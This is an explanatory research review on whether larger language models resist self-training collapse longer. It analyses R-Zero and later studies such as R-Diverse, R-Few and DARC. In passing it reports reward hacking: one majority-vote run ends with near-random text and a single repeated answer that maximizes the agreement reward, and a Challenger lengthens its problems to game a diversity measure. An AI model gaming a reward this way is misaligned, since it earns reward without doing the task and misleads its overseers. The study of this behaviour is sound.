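# Do larger models resist self-training collapse longer?

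## What is self-training collapse, and how is its onset measured?

Self-training collapse is a sustained fall in a language model's real performance, usually after a period of improvement, as the model continues to train on its own outputs. In a self-training loop, a developer has the model answer a batch of questions, selects or scores the answers without an answer key, trains the model on the results, and repeats the process. Test scores often rise at first, sometimes as fast as they would if the model had correct answers to learn from, but in many experiments they later fall.

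Such loops are attractive because they could avoid the cost of collecting correct answers. Much recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from reinforcement learning, in which each answer earns a reward (a number, often just 1 or 0) and an update to the model makes well-rewarded answers more probable. Assigning rewards requires knowing which answers deserve them. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) argues that this knowledge is already expensive to collect and becomes harder to get as models reach expert level. A loop with no answer key would avoid this problem if it kept working, and one widely cited experiment suggests that larger models keep improving for longer. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reported that the larger models it tested reached their best scores later. Size here means parameter count, the number of adjustable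 numerical weights in a model, so a "4B" model has about four billion.

Whether that finding holds generally depends on what one counts as collapse and how one dates it, and researchers do both in different ways.

### One turn of the loop

*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the plainest version of self-training, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with seven billion parameters. In each round, the model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems. For each problem, a program extracts the model's final answers and takes the most frequent one (the majority vote) as the pseudo-label, which is treated as correct although nobody has checked it. Solutions that end in the pseudo-label earn a reward of 1, and all others earn 0. The model is then updated once before the next 16 problems.

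Suppose 18 of the 32 solutions to a problem end in 42 and nine end in 41, so 42 becomes the pseudo-label. If the true answer is 42, the update is much the same as it would be with an answer key. If the true answer is 41, the nine correct solutions receive no reward, the model becomes less likely to write them again, and nothing inside the training loop reveals the mistake. Label accuracy is the share of pseudo-labels that match the true answers. Researchers can compute it only if they get the true answers from outside the loop.

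Either way, the 32 answers will probably agree more next time. This narrowing is measured by policy entropy, which is high when a model's sampled outputs vary a lot and falls towards zero as the model becomes certain. For example, a model that splits evenly between two answers has an entropy of one bit over those answers. He et al. found that majority-vote training reduced entropy faster than training on true answers did.

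### Votes, self-play and selection

Reinforcement learning on majority votes still needs an existing set of problems, whereas Challenger–Solver self-play generates its own. R-Zero starts from two copies of the same base model, a Challenger that writes problems and a Solver that answers them. The Challenger trains first, for five updates, on a reward of 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the share of the Solver's ten answers that match the most common one. A problem earns 1 if half the answers agree and 0.2 if nine out of ten do, minus a penalty if it nearly duplicates another problem. The Challenger then writes 8,000 problems, a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers match the majority, and the Solver trains for 15 updates with the voted answers as pseudo-labels. This full round of generating data and training on it is one iteration. The problems change along with the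 Solver, so a drop in label accuracy may come from harder problems as much as from a worse model.

Self-play can replace votes with an external verifier, a check whose result does not depend on the model. *Absolute Zero* (2025) describes a single model that both proposes and solves coding tasks, where running the code can settle whether an answer is right. This difference is easy to miss because this paper and the vote-based one both have "zero data" in their titles.

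In fine-tuning on selected outputs, the selection happens before training. The model then learns to reproduce the selected texts in full, as in ordinary training, without rewards. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces the approach to STaR, which samples chains of reasoning, keeps those that reach the correct answer, fine-tunes the model on them, and repeats. STaR needs an answer key to decide which chains to keep, but some later methods based on it use the model's own judgement instead. Self-Verified Distillation, for instance, begins with unlabelled questions and prompts the same model to check its candidate solutions. Each iteration of these methods usually involves generating a whole dataset and doing a full training run on it.

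### A plateau, a fall, and a loss of rare content

On DAPO, a set of 17,398 mostly competition-style problems, Shafayat and colleagues saw scores on held-out tests rise about as fast as they did with true answers, peak at around 400 to 600 updates, and then deteriorate. A comparison run trained on true answers kept improving slowly. The self-assigned reward jumped at about the same time as the test scores fell. The model's outputs had become near-random text followed by the same answer almost regardless of the problem, which maximizes a reward based only on agreement. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes the same pattern, with the reward going to one while accuracy drops. Dating the peak therefore requires a test with true answers, because the self-assigned reward doesn't reveal it.

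When Shafayat and colleagues ran the same method on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, accuracy rose to a plateau and stayed there, even though the model again ended up repeating a single answer across samples of nearly every problem. They conjecture that with so few problems, the votes soon become unanimous and leave nothing to learn. The update depends on the difference between each reward and the group's average, and that difference is zero when all 32 rewards are equal. Low entropy alone therefore does not distinguish a plateau from a collapse.

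The phrase "model collapse" is mostly used in a different literature. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied models trained, generation after generation, on the output of earlier models. This process need not involve a vote or reward. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, quote an earlier version of that work, which separates early collapse, when a model loses the rare content in the tails of its data, from late collapse, when distinct kinds of content blur together until the output barely resembles the original. A model could lose rare phrases this way and still improve on an arithmetic test. Ding calls this failure "related but distinct", which seems right.

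Even that literature uses the word "collapse" in different ways. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case they describe, the error of an image generator trained on synthetic pictures doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group called this collapse because the error had increased at all, while another took the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had not grown without limit. At the end of 2025, *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) still noted that the field had no general definition.

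For loops that train models to solve problems, a workable definition of collapse is a sustained fall in true performance after the peak, while the loop continues. This excludes plateaus and any loss of rare content that doesn't lower the test score. How long a fall must last to count as sustained is a judgement, but a single bad checkpoint (a saved copy of the model that researchers test) is clearly too little. The definition rightly leaves the cause open. Chen and colleagues describe coding runs in which scores climbed and then collapsed, sometimes to near zero, even though a genuine verifier supplied the reward.

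### Dating the peak

The peak iteration is the one with the highest measured test performance. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) derives the whole test-error curve for a simple setting, linear regression in which a model is repeatedly refit to its own predictions. Under suitable conditions, the error falls and then rises over the rounds, and the best place to stop is where it is lowest. An experimenter with a language model may have only half a dozen scores and must guess the curve between them. The two series below are invented to show what can go wrong.

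| Invented test scores (% correct) | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 50 | 47 | 44 | 41 | 38 |
| Model B | 44 | 45 | 46 | 47 | 45 | 39 |

Model B resists collapse longer than Model A only if onset means the iteration at which the score peaks, which is iteration 3 for B and iteration 1 for A. If onset means falling below the starting score, the two models tie, since both are above it at iteration 4 and below it at iteration 5. Model A also improves more, gaining ten points to peak at 50, while B gains three to peak at 47. At iteration 3, A has lost six points from its peak but is still four points above its starting score, a larger gain than B ever reaches.

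The measured onset also depends on when the experimenter tests the models. With tests only at iterations 2 and 4, both models would have appeared to peak at 2. If the experiment had ended at iteration 3, B's last score would have been its best, and nobody could have known whether its scores would then fall or keep rising.

The measured onset also depends on the unit used to count training, because papers define an iteration differently. For Shafayat and colleagues, an iteration is one update on 16 problems and 512 answers. An R-Zero iteration has 15 Solver updates, which cover 1,920 problems and 9,600 answers if its batch size of 128 counts problems. A peak at 400 to 600 iterations of the first kind is roughly ten times later than a peak at iteration 3 of the second when counted in updates, but less than twice as late when counted in problems processed (6,400 to 9,600 against 5,760).

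"Examples seen" is ambiguous because it may or may not count repeats. He and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on sets of between 32 and 16,384 problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. The runs on 32 and 128 problems stayed stable, while all those on 512 or more became unstable. Every run processed 19,200 problems, counting repeats, but the model went through the smallest set 600 times and the largest barely more than once. The unstable runs had more distinct problems than the stable ones, although they made fewer passes through the data.

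Within a study that holds its settings fixed, the number of updates rises in step with the number of problems processed, which supports comparisons like R-Zero's. This relationship does not hold across studies, and He and colleagues also found that the mini-batch size and the number of answers sampled per problem change when performance falls. Even with identical settings, the same number of updates may move two models different distances from their starting points. In the same dataset experiment, the 512-problem run drifted about twice as far from its starting model as the 32-problem run, by a standard measure of the distance between output distributions. If a larger model drifts less per update, it could peak at a later step without being more robust.

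The peak marks where decline begins, but some measures mark a different event. The Model Collapse Step that He and colleagues propose is the update at which reward accuracy, the agreement between the self-assigned reward and the true one, drops below 1%, which indicates near-total failure.

All of these dates are uncertain because test scores are noisy. On a test of 500 questions, a model that gets 70% right has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), about two percentage points. Giving every checkpoint the same questions cancels part of this error, but Model B's scores of 46, 47 and 45 could still easily come out in another order, which would move its peak. Model A's jump to 50 is less likely to be noise. The flatter the top of the curve, the less certain the date of the peak. Using several tests helps, and it is reassuring that Shafayat and colleagues found the peak at nearly the same update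 on each of their held-out sets, though these were all mathematics.

Wide gaps between checkpoints also make it hard to tell when a model peaked. Huang and colleagues plotted a score every 15 Solver updates, and their smallest model scored highest at the first of these checkpoints. Even if each curve has a single peak and no noise, a best score at update 15 only places the true peak between updates 0 and 30, and a best score at update 30 places it between 15 and 45. Because these ranges overlap, a small model that peaked at update 28 could appear to peak before a larger one that peaked at 17. This would require two rather lopsided curves, but scores taken 15 updates apart cannot rule it out.

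## What did the R-Zero experiment find across three model sizes?

Huang and colleagues ran R-Zero on three sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. The 0.6B model reached its best mathematics score after one iteration, the 1.7B model after two and the 4B model after three. They wrote that "the larger the model, the later the onset of performance degradation", but cautioned that size did not prevent the decline, since the 4B model's score dropped in the fourth iteration.

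For each of the three models, the best checkpoint scored less than one point above the second-best, so the strength of the claim depends heavily on how noisy the scores are.

### How a round of R-Zero works

The Challenger gets the highest reward for a problem on which half of the Solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues chose this target on theoretical grounds. They cite earlier work which found that a model's current behaviour differs from the best behaviour it could learn by at least p(1 − p)/2β², where p is the chance of a correct answer and β is a constant of the training method. The difference here is KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. This lower bound is largest when p is one half, where p(1 − p) is 0.25, compared with 0.09 when p is 0.9. The Solver's guaranteed room for improvement is therefore greatest on problems it gets right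 half the time.

That argument concerns correct answers, but R-Zero has no answer key, so it uses the share of answers that agree in place of the share that are correct. The Challenger gets the same reward whether the Solver gives the same wrong answer five times out of ten or the right answer five times out of ten. A badly worded problem with no definite answer may also get that reward.

Two rules stop the Challenger from earning rewards too easily. A problem in the wrong format earns nothing, and a near-duplicate earns less. A program groups problems in the same batch that share much of their wording, and each one loses an amount equal to its group's share of the batch. If near-copies of one problem make up 30% of a batch, each loses 0.3, so even one of ideal difficulty earns only 0.7. Without this penalty, the Challenger could find one suitable problem and keep rewriting it.

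The filter keeps problems for which three to seven of ten answers match. This removes problems that are too easy and those whose answers are too scattered for the vote to mean much. The lower limit is still generous, since an answer given only three times out of ten can become the pseudo-label.

The Solver makes 15 updates per iteration using GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which subtracts the average reward for a problem from each answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation. If a share p of the answers match the pseudo-label, each matching answer gets a weight of √((1 − p)/p) and each of the others gets −√(p/(1 − p)). These weights are +1 and −1 when half the answers match, and about +1.53 and −0.65 when three in ten match. Each matching answer therefore gets the most weight on problems where agreement was barely high enough to pass the filter, whether or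 not the label is right. GRPO also limits the size of each update and penalizes the model for drifting too far from its earlier version.

Most of the benefit comes from training the Challenger. The untrained 4B model averaged 42.58 on the mathematics tests, and one full iteration of R-Zero raised this to 48.06. When Huang and colleagues left the Challenger untrained, the Solver reached only 44.36, so about two-thirds of the gain disappeared. Removing the repetition penalty gave 45.76, and removing the filter gave 47.35.

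In R-Zero, the Challenger and the Solver start from the same base model, so the 4B Solver learned from problems written by a 4B Challenger, and the 0.6B Solver learned from those written by a 0.6B Challenger. If the smallest Solver declined early, the cause could be its own limited capacity or the problems it learned from. Pairing a small Solver with a large Challenger would help separate these explanations, but the comparison always uses matching sizes.

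### The scores at each checkpoint

The score is a plain average over seven mathematics tests, which range from the school-level word problems of GSM8K to the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. OpenAI's GPT-4o judged whether each final answer matched the correct one. On AMC (another set of American competition problems) and the two AIME tests, a model's score is averaged over 32 sampled answers per problem. On the other four tests, the model answers each problem once, choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step.

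Huang and colleagues give these averages, with an 8B model that they followed for three iterations only:

| Average mathematics score (%) | Start | 15 updates | 30 updates | 45 updates | 60 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.77 | **27.39** | 27.15 | 25.05 | 25.15 |
| 1.7B | 32.71 | 39.19 | **39.20** | 37.03 | 38.27 |
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | **49.07** | 46.52 |
| 8B | 48.64 | 52.39 | 53.24 | **53.62** | not given |

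The timing of the 1.7B model's peak is the least certain of the three. Its score at 30 updates is 0.01 points higher than its score at 15. One extra correct answer on MATH-500, the 500-question test in the set, would raise the seven-test average by almost three times that much. The two scores are practically equal, and if the true curve has a single smooth peak, it probably lies between the two checkpoints. The 0.6B model's first two scores are also close, at 27.39 and 27.15, so its peak could lie in the same range. These results do not clearly show that the 1.7B model peaked later than the 0.6B model.

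The 4B model's third iteration beat its second by 0.63 points, but all of that gain came from AMC, which rose by 4.77 points while the average of the other six tests fell by 0.06. Without AMC, the 4B model would have peaked at the second iteration, as the 1.7B model did. The AIME scores are also erratic. On the 2025 competition, the 4B model fell from 9.17% after one iteration to 4.27% after two, even though its overall average rose. Because all seven tests count equally, that drop on 30 problems lowered the average by 0.7 points.

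Comparing the models over the same stretch of training gives a clearer contrast than comparing when each one peaked, and it doesn't depend on hundredths of a point. Between 15 and 45 updates, the 0.6B model lost 2.34 points and the 1.7B model lost 2.16, while the 4B model gained 1.01 and the 8B model gained 1.23. This suggests a division between the two smaller models and the two larger ones, which is a more modest finding than a peak that comes steadily later as size increases.

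Over the last 15 updates, the 1.7B model regained 1.24 points, more than half of what it had lost, and the 0.6B model rose slightly, but the 4B model lost 2.55 points. That was a larger fall from its peak than either smaller model had at any checkpoint. The 4B model had gained 6.49 points at its peak and kept only 61% of that gain at 60 updates, while the 1.7B model kept 86% of its peak gain and the 0.6B model kept 79%. If resilience means keeping the gains from training, the largest model did worst at the final checkpoint.

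The evidence for the 4B model's decline also comes only from that one checkpoint. Collapse, as defined here, requires a sustained fall, and a single low score doesn't show whether the next would have been lower or would have recovered, as the 1.7B model's partly did. Only the 0.6B model has two consecutive scores well below its peak. Its loss was still moderate, because it finished several points above where it started, as did the other two models. The failure was much more severe in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote runs, where the model ended up giving almost the same answer to every problem.

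### How much weight the ordering can bear

Some of the uncertainty is visible in the published figures. The version that Huang and colleagues published at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026 contains two sets of averages for the 8B model. One is in the table above, and the other, in the main results, starts at 49.18 and rises to 53.39, 53.84 and 54.69. The difference between the two sets varies from 0.5 to 1.1 points, so the gain from the first iteration to the second is 0.45 points in the main results and 0.85 in the table above.

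At least part of the discrepancy comes from AIME. An appendix repeats the untrained 8B model's scores with the same results on five tests but different ones on the two AIME competitions, and the seven scores there average exactly 48.64. The appendix also repeats the 4B model's scores after three iterations. Only the AIME results differ, and they raise the average from 49.07 to 49.93. That 0.86-point change, with no further training, is larger than the 4B model's lead over its previous checkpoint and almost as large as its whole gain from the first iteration to the third (1.01).

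The 4B model's peak may still be in the right place, since the order of its checkpoints would be the same if the second way of scoring AIME raised every score equally. But the 8B figures show that such shifts can be uneven. Differences of half a point are weak evidence when treating two small tests differently can change a score by more than that.

Even if the peaks were measured accurately, the pattern could easily have arisen by chance. If size made no difference and the three models peaked at different times, the peaks would run in order from smallest model to largest one time in six. But the 0.6B and 1.7B models may not really have peaked at different times. If each model is equally likely to peak at any of the four checkpoints, and neighbouring sizes may tie as long as the 4B model peaks later than the 0.6B model, then 16 of the 64 possible combinations, or one in four, would appear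 to support the claim. This second figure is only a rough guide, because real checkpoints are not equally likely to be peaks.

The case for some effect of size improves if one adds the models outside the size comparison. Huang and colleagues also trained OctoThinker-3B and OctoThinker-8B, which other researchers had built by continuing to train Meta's Llama 3.1 models. Both improved in every one of three iterations:

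| Average mathematics score (%) | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

Across both families, all four models with at least three billion parameters had their best score so far at the third iteration, while the two smaller models had already peaked. There are 15 ways to choose two models out of six, so if size were irrelevant, the two early peaks would belong to the two smallest models only one time in 15. This is probably the best evidence for a size effect in R-Zero, but it looks somewhat stronger than it is because the results suggested where to draw the line between small and large. OctoThinker-8B also counts as still improving only because of slight gains, 0.43 points in the second iteration and 0.29 in the third.

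The results for the larger models don't show how far any such effect extends. Of the four models with at least three billion parameters, only Qwen3-4B has a published score after a fourth iteration, at 60 updates, and that was where its score dropped. At 45 updates, both it and the 8B model had their best scores yet, after modest recent gains. The 8B model might have kept improving for several more rounds, or it might also have dropped at 60 updates. Its results are compatible with a later peak, but they are not evidence that doubling the size from 4B to 8B delayed the drop.

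The timing of the peak depended on more than model size. When one 4B model played both Challenger and Solver, the best score came after the first iteration, as it did for the 0.6B model in the standard version. Huang and colleagues also concluded that falling label accuracy alone could not explain the timing of the declines.

The most important missing information is how much the results would vary between repeated runs. Huang and colleagues show one series of scores for each model size, with no error bars. Even starting from the same base model, random sampling would give each run different Challenger problems and Solver answers. Those differences could grow over several rounds, because each round's training data depends on the models from the previous round.

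Lin (2026), in *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*, found a wide spread between repeated runs in a related setting. Lin trained Qwen2.5 models on competitive-programming tasks over ten consecutive stretches of 20 updates, using a program to check whether each solution worked. One version, which added safeguards against collapse, was run three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made during training. Two runs did better than the version without the safeguards, but the third fell sharply in the final stretch. Scores averaged 17.0% and ranged from 0 to 28.1%. Depending on the seed, someone who had done only one run could have concluded either that the safeguards helped or that they failed completely.

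R-Zero trains on mathematics with majority votes, so its scores may vary much less between runs than Lin found. They certainly moved less within the experiment. But a difference of about one point between runs would be enough to undermine the size claim, because it would change the order of the first two peaks or move the 4B model's peak back by an iteration, and a second run might also have put its one sharp drop somewhere other than the last checkpoint.

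## Do later reinforcement learning experiments repeat the finding?

Later experiments repeat part of the finding. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) followed R-Zero for five iterations at both 4B and 8B, whereas Huang and colleagues followed the 8B model for three. The 8B model lost far less of its improvement than the 4B model did, but it did not clearly peak later.

*Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) and *DARC* (Fan, Ye and Lin, 2026) also compare R-Zero with a modified version at the same two sizes. Both tabulate final scores for each size, which don't show when a model peaked.

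### R-Zero after the third iteration

Li and colleagues kept R-Zero's 15 Solver updates per iteration and averaged the same seven mathematics tests as Huang and colleagues.

| Average mathematics score under R-Zero (%) | Start | Iteration 3 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.58 | 49.07 | 42.9 |
| 8B | 49.18 | 54.69 | 53.1 |

The 4B model lost 6.2 points in two iterations and finished about 0.3 points above its starting score. Huang and colleagues had only one low score for this model, at the fourth iteration, which could have been a temporary dip. The fifth iteration's score makes that unlikely, and the 4B run now fits the definition of collapse.

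The 8B model lost 1.6 points over the same two iterations. It kept 71% of the gain it had made by iteration 3, while the 4B model kept about 5%. This is a large difference in how far the models fell, but the original claim was about when they began to fall. Li and colleagues write that R-Zero "collapses after iteration 3-4" across the two sizes and two ways of averaging the tests. The 8B model therefore peaked at the same iteration as the 4B model or one iteration later.

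It is also doubtful that the 8B model collapsed at all. Li and colleagues' overall score gives equal weight to the mathematics average and three tests of general reasoning. For the 8B model, this score is 38.73 in their main results and 39.2 at iteration 5. If both numbers come from one run, the three general tests must have risen by about 1.2 points on average while mathematics fell. Li and colleagues nevertheless say the overall score had degraded by iteration 5. It may have been higher still at iteration 4, or the two numbers may come from different runs.

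The falls in the table may compare the third iteration of one run with the fifth iteration of another. At both sizes, the R-Zero averages that Li and colleagues give for iteration 3 match, to the second decimal place, the ones Huang and colleagues published. A new run would almost never reproduce the scores that closely, so Li and colleagues probably copied them from the original paper. A difference between runs could easily account for the 1.6-point fall at 8B, but the 6.2-point fall at 4B would be harder to explain that way.

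Even at face value, this is one comparison between two models, and the larger one would hold up better half the time even if size made no difference. The smaller Qwen3 models don't fit the pattern, since after four iterations Huang and colleagues' 0.6B and 1.7B models had both kept more of their peak gains than the 4B model had. The 4B model looks unusually fragile among the four sizes, which would be unexpected if durability simply increased with size.

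### Final scores at 4B and 8B

Yu and colleagues, four of whom also worked on R-Zero, reran R-Zero as a baseline for R-Few, a version that adds a small set of human examples. Fan and colleagues took their Qwen3 baseline scores for R-Zero from that paper, so the two projects include only one rerun. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests, without AIME, so they can't be compared with the seven-test averages above.

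| Final average on five mathematics tests (%) | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.1 | 63.3 |
| R-Zero | 61.1 | 67.6 |
| R-Few, 1% of the human examples | 63.5 | 69.7 |
| R-Few, 5% of the human examples | 63.8 | 71.0 |
| DARC | 66.7 | 71.1 |

R-Zero appears to have helped the 4B model almost twice as much as the 8B model, with gains of 8.0 and 4.3 points. Most of this difference comes from the GSM8K word problems. Yu and colleagues scored the untrained 4B model at 72.6% on them, while Li and colleagues list 87.79%, presumably because the two teams prompted or graded it differently. Without GSM8K, the gains are nearly equal, at 5.5 points for the 4B model and 5.0 for the 8B.

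The rerun also gives a rough idea of how much R-Zero's results vary between papers. The R-Zero scores that Li and colleagues list for iteration 3 average 65.3 at 4B and 69.5 at 8B on these five tests. Yu and colleagues' rerun scored 4.2 points lower at 4B and 1.9 points lower at 8B. Chance and differences in grading and training settings could all contribute, as could collapse if the rerun continued past its peak. The 4.2-point gap is several times larger than the differences between neighbouring checkpoints that determined the peaks in the original experiment.

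### Preventing repetition across iterations

R-Zero's repetition penalty compares only the wording of problems in the same batch, so it misses problems repeated from earlier iterations and problems with a new story that need the same method. Counting chickens and rabbits from their heads and legs, for instance, takes the same algebra as counting cars and motorcycles from their wheels. Li and colleagues argue that this hidden repetition causes R-Zero's decline, because the Solver keeps training on the same few skills.

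GPT-4o compared new problems with the three most similar ones from earlier iterations, and the share it judged to be duplicates rose from 71% to 84% over the R-Zero run. Both figures are probably too high, because GPT-4o was instructed to count any two problems that use the same technique as duplicates and to lean towards "duplicate" when unsure, so the increase is better evidence than the level.

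Their method, R-Diverse, keeps a record of the problems from all earlier iterations that passed the difficulty filter. A separate coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, translates each problem into a short Python function that solves it, without the names or story. Another model converts the function into a list of numbers, and the cosine similarity between two such lists (1 when they point in the same direction) measures how alike the solutions are. The Challenger then pays a penalty for each new problem:

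½ × (highest similarity − 0.5) + ½ × (average similarity − 0.25)

Here the program compares the new problem with everything in the record and sets any negative bracket to zero. If a new problem has a similarity of 0.9 to its closest match and 0.35 on average, the penalty is ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.25. In Li and colleagues' version of the reward, a problem of ideal difficulty receives 0.5, so this penalty would halve its reward. The same similarity measure replaces word overlap in the penalty for repetition within a batch. Problems from earlier iterations also make up 30% of the Solver's training set, so that it doesn't forget old skills.

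| Average mathematics score under R-Diverse (%) | Start | Iteration 1 | Iteration 2 | Iteration 3 | Iteration 4 | Iteration 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 42.58 | 48.98 | 50.07 | 50.68 | 51.63 | 52.59 |
| 8B | 49.18 | 54.18 | 54.70 | 55.40 | 55.95 | 56.46 |

With R-Diverse, both models improved in every iteration, so neither reached a measurable peak and the difference in durability disappeared. At iteration 5, R-Diverse scored 3.4 points higher than R-Zero at 8B and 9.7 points higher at 4B, where R-Zero had declined more. The 4B model may have collapsed because its own Challenger gave it repetitive problems. If so, part of the apparent size effect comes from the Challenger rather than the Solver's ability to withstand bad training. Measuring how repetitive the Challenger's problems became at each size would help test this.

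The larger model, at 8B, appeared closer to its peak by the end than the 4B model. Its last gain came entirely from AMC, which rose by 6.57 points, while its average on the other six tests fell from 55.37 to 54.87. The 4B model's average on the same six tests rose from 50.73 to 51.31. These are small changes from single runs, but they don't suggest that the larger model would have lasted longer.

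Five iterations are also only 75 Solver updates, and the original R-Zero showed no apparent decline at 4B until the 45th, so R-Diverse may have postponed a decline without removing its cause. When Li and colleagues removed the record of past problems, the 4B model scored 49.62, and when they removed the code-based comparison, it scored 50.50. If those scores also come from the fifth iteration, either half of the method alone seems to prevent most of the collapse.

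R-Diverse is slightly less self-contained than R-Zero because it uses a coding model from outside the loop, which is larger than the 4B model being trained. The coding model affects which problems the Challenger writes but doesn't give the Solver any answers.

### Adding human examples

R-Few adds some human data to the self-training loop. Yu and colleagues drew 1% or 5% of the examples in WebInstruct, a collection of about 232,000 questions and answers from the web, which gave them roughly 2,300 or 11,600 examples. R-Few gives the Challenger up to five of these, picked at random, before it writes a problem. The Solver trains on human and generated problems that it solves between 30% and 70% of the time, with extra weight on the human ones.

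This test processed more problems than R-Diverse's. Its Solver made 100 updates with a batch size of 512, while R-Diverse's made 75 with a batch size of 128. If both batch sizes count problems, the totals are 51,200 and 9,600. The Challenger made five updates for every ten Solver updates.

In the R-Zero rerun, the variety of word pairs in the Challenger's problems fell from 35 to below 20 on Yu and colleagues' scale during the first 50 updates. It then recovered only because the problems became much longer, and longer texts contain more distinct word pairs even when their mathematics is no more varied. Yu and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking, meaning that the Challenger earned reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Under R-Few, both length and variety stayed stable. In both studies, a penalty on similar wording failed to keep the problems varied, which supports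 Li and colleagues' diagnosis.

Yu and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more from human guidance. On the five mathematics tests, the 5% version scored higher than R-Zero by 3.4 points at 8B and 2.7 at 4B. That 0.7-point difference is weak support, because two reports of the same method can differ by 4.2 points. The 4B model also improved more over its starting score, by 10.7 points compared with 7.7 for the 8B model.

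Yu and colleagues report that R-Few delays the plateau seen in R-Zero. Their final scores can't show whether the delay was longer at 8B. R-Few also uses human examples that come with answers, so it no longer trains without an answer key.

### Separating question-setting from solving

Fan and colleagues blame the way the Challenger and the Solver keep changing in response to each other. They illustrate the problem with a toy model in which a single number, φ, describes the Solver's ability and another, τ, describes a problem's difficulty. The Solver's chance of success is

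P = 1 / (1 + e^−(φ − τ)),

which is one half when difficulty equals ability. The Challenger's reward is −|P − ½|, so it does best by writing problems exactly at the Solver's level. After each round, the Solver's ability changes by a fixed amount, η.

Suppose the Solver's ability is 0 and the Challenger writes problems of difficulty 0.2. The Solver succeeds 45% of the time, so the problems are slightly too hard, and the Challenger learns to make them easier, say 0.1. But the Solver then improves to 0.5. It would have solved 57% of the old problems, and it solves 60% of the new ones. The Challenger's update would have suited the old Solver, but it made the problems even further from the ideal difficulty for the improved one.

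Fan and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the problems cluster between the Solver's present ability and its next one, provided that the Challenger takes a small enough step. The error comes from targeting the Solver's present ability, which is about to change, rather than from noise or an excessive learning rate.

The proof shows that the Challenger can choose problems poorly, but not that the Solver gets worse. In the toy model, the Solver changes by η regardless of which problems it receives, and there are no wrong labels. R-Zero also retrains the Challenger against each new Solver, which may correct its choice of problems. The toy model doesn't include parameter count, so it can't be used to predict which size would peak first without assuming that larger models improve by more or less per round.

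Fan and colleagues also reran R-Zero and tested Solvers from different iterations on problems from different Challengers, treating answers from another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as correct. The third Challenger's problems were harder, the fourth's were easier for every Solver, and the fifth's were harder again.

They also note that Solvers averaged only 44.3% on problems from the matching Challenger, below the 50% target. This is weaker evidence because R-Zero's target measures agreement with the vote, and accuracy will be lower than agreement if many of the votes are wrong.

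R-Diverse did better on a similar check. Li and colleagues took 200 problems from each Challenger and gave them to the Solver that Challenger had trained against, using GPT-4o's answers as the reference. The Solvers' accuracy stayed between 47.0% and 50.5%. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 47.5% on the first Challenger's problems to 39.0% on the fifth's, so the problems were getting harder overall. R-Diverse still alternates between training the two roles, which suggests that alternation need not produce large swings.

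DARC removes the alternation. The Challenger trains once, against a fixed copy of the starting model. It receives a document and a target difficulty (80%, 50% or 20% success) and earns more reward the closer its problem comes to the target. It then writes the whole training set, and the Solver works through the problems from easy to hard. The same model produces the pseudo-labels by majority vote, but it is given the source document for this step, while the Solver in training is given only the question.

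Fan and colleagues found that validation scores rose during DARC's Solver training and did not fall later. But DARC has no repeated rounds like R-Zero's, so there is no peak iteration to compare across model sizes.

It is also unclear how much of DARC's advantage comes from separating the two roles. When Fan and colleagues trained the 4B model only to predict the text of the same documents, it scored 62.9 on the five mathematics tests, higher than R-Zero's 61.1. At 8B, the same training scored only 65.5, compared with 71.1 for DARC. The documents did little to improve the labels. When seeing the document changed the 4B model's result, it helped only 50.9% of the time.

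R-Zero always paired a Challenger and a Solver of the same size. In another experiment, Fan and colleagues gave the 4B Challenger's problems to Solvers of other sizes. The 8B Solver scored 70.9, almost the same as the 71.1 it reached with its own Challenger. A 4B model can therefore write problems good enough for a model twice its size.

The 1.7B Solver improved by only 1.8 points, from 49.6 to 51.4, even though its problems came from a larger model. Poor problems are therefore probably not the only thing limiting small Solvers. However, the problems may have been too hard for the 1.7B model, and its pseudo-labels may have been worse. The experiment also did not measure how long the model could keep its gain.

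### Stopping early or freezing the labels

Shafayat and colleagues tested two simpler remedies on their 7B model, which learned from majority votes on existing problems. One was to stop training when performance peaked, which they judged using the true answers to 1% of the DAPO problems (about 174) that they had set aside. The checkpoint they chose this way was also close to the best on their other tests.

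Early stopping makes a model's resistance to collapse matter less, though it doesn't increase that resistance. Stopping R-Zero at iteration 3 would have preserved the gain that the 4B model lost over the next two iterations. A developer with a small answer key would then choose a model size by how high its performance peaks and how much it costs to reach that peak, rather than by when the peak occurs.

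The other remedy was to generate all the pseudo-labels with the untrained model and never update them. A model that gives the same answer to every problem then gets almost no reward, because its answers no longer change the votes. Training became much more stable, and the model performed about as well as it did with continually updated votes. However, the model can never correct a wrong label, no matter how much it improves.

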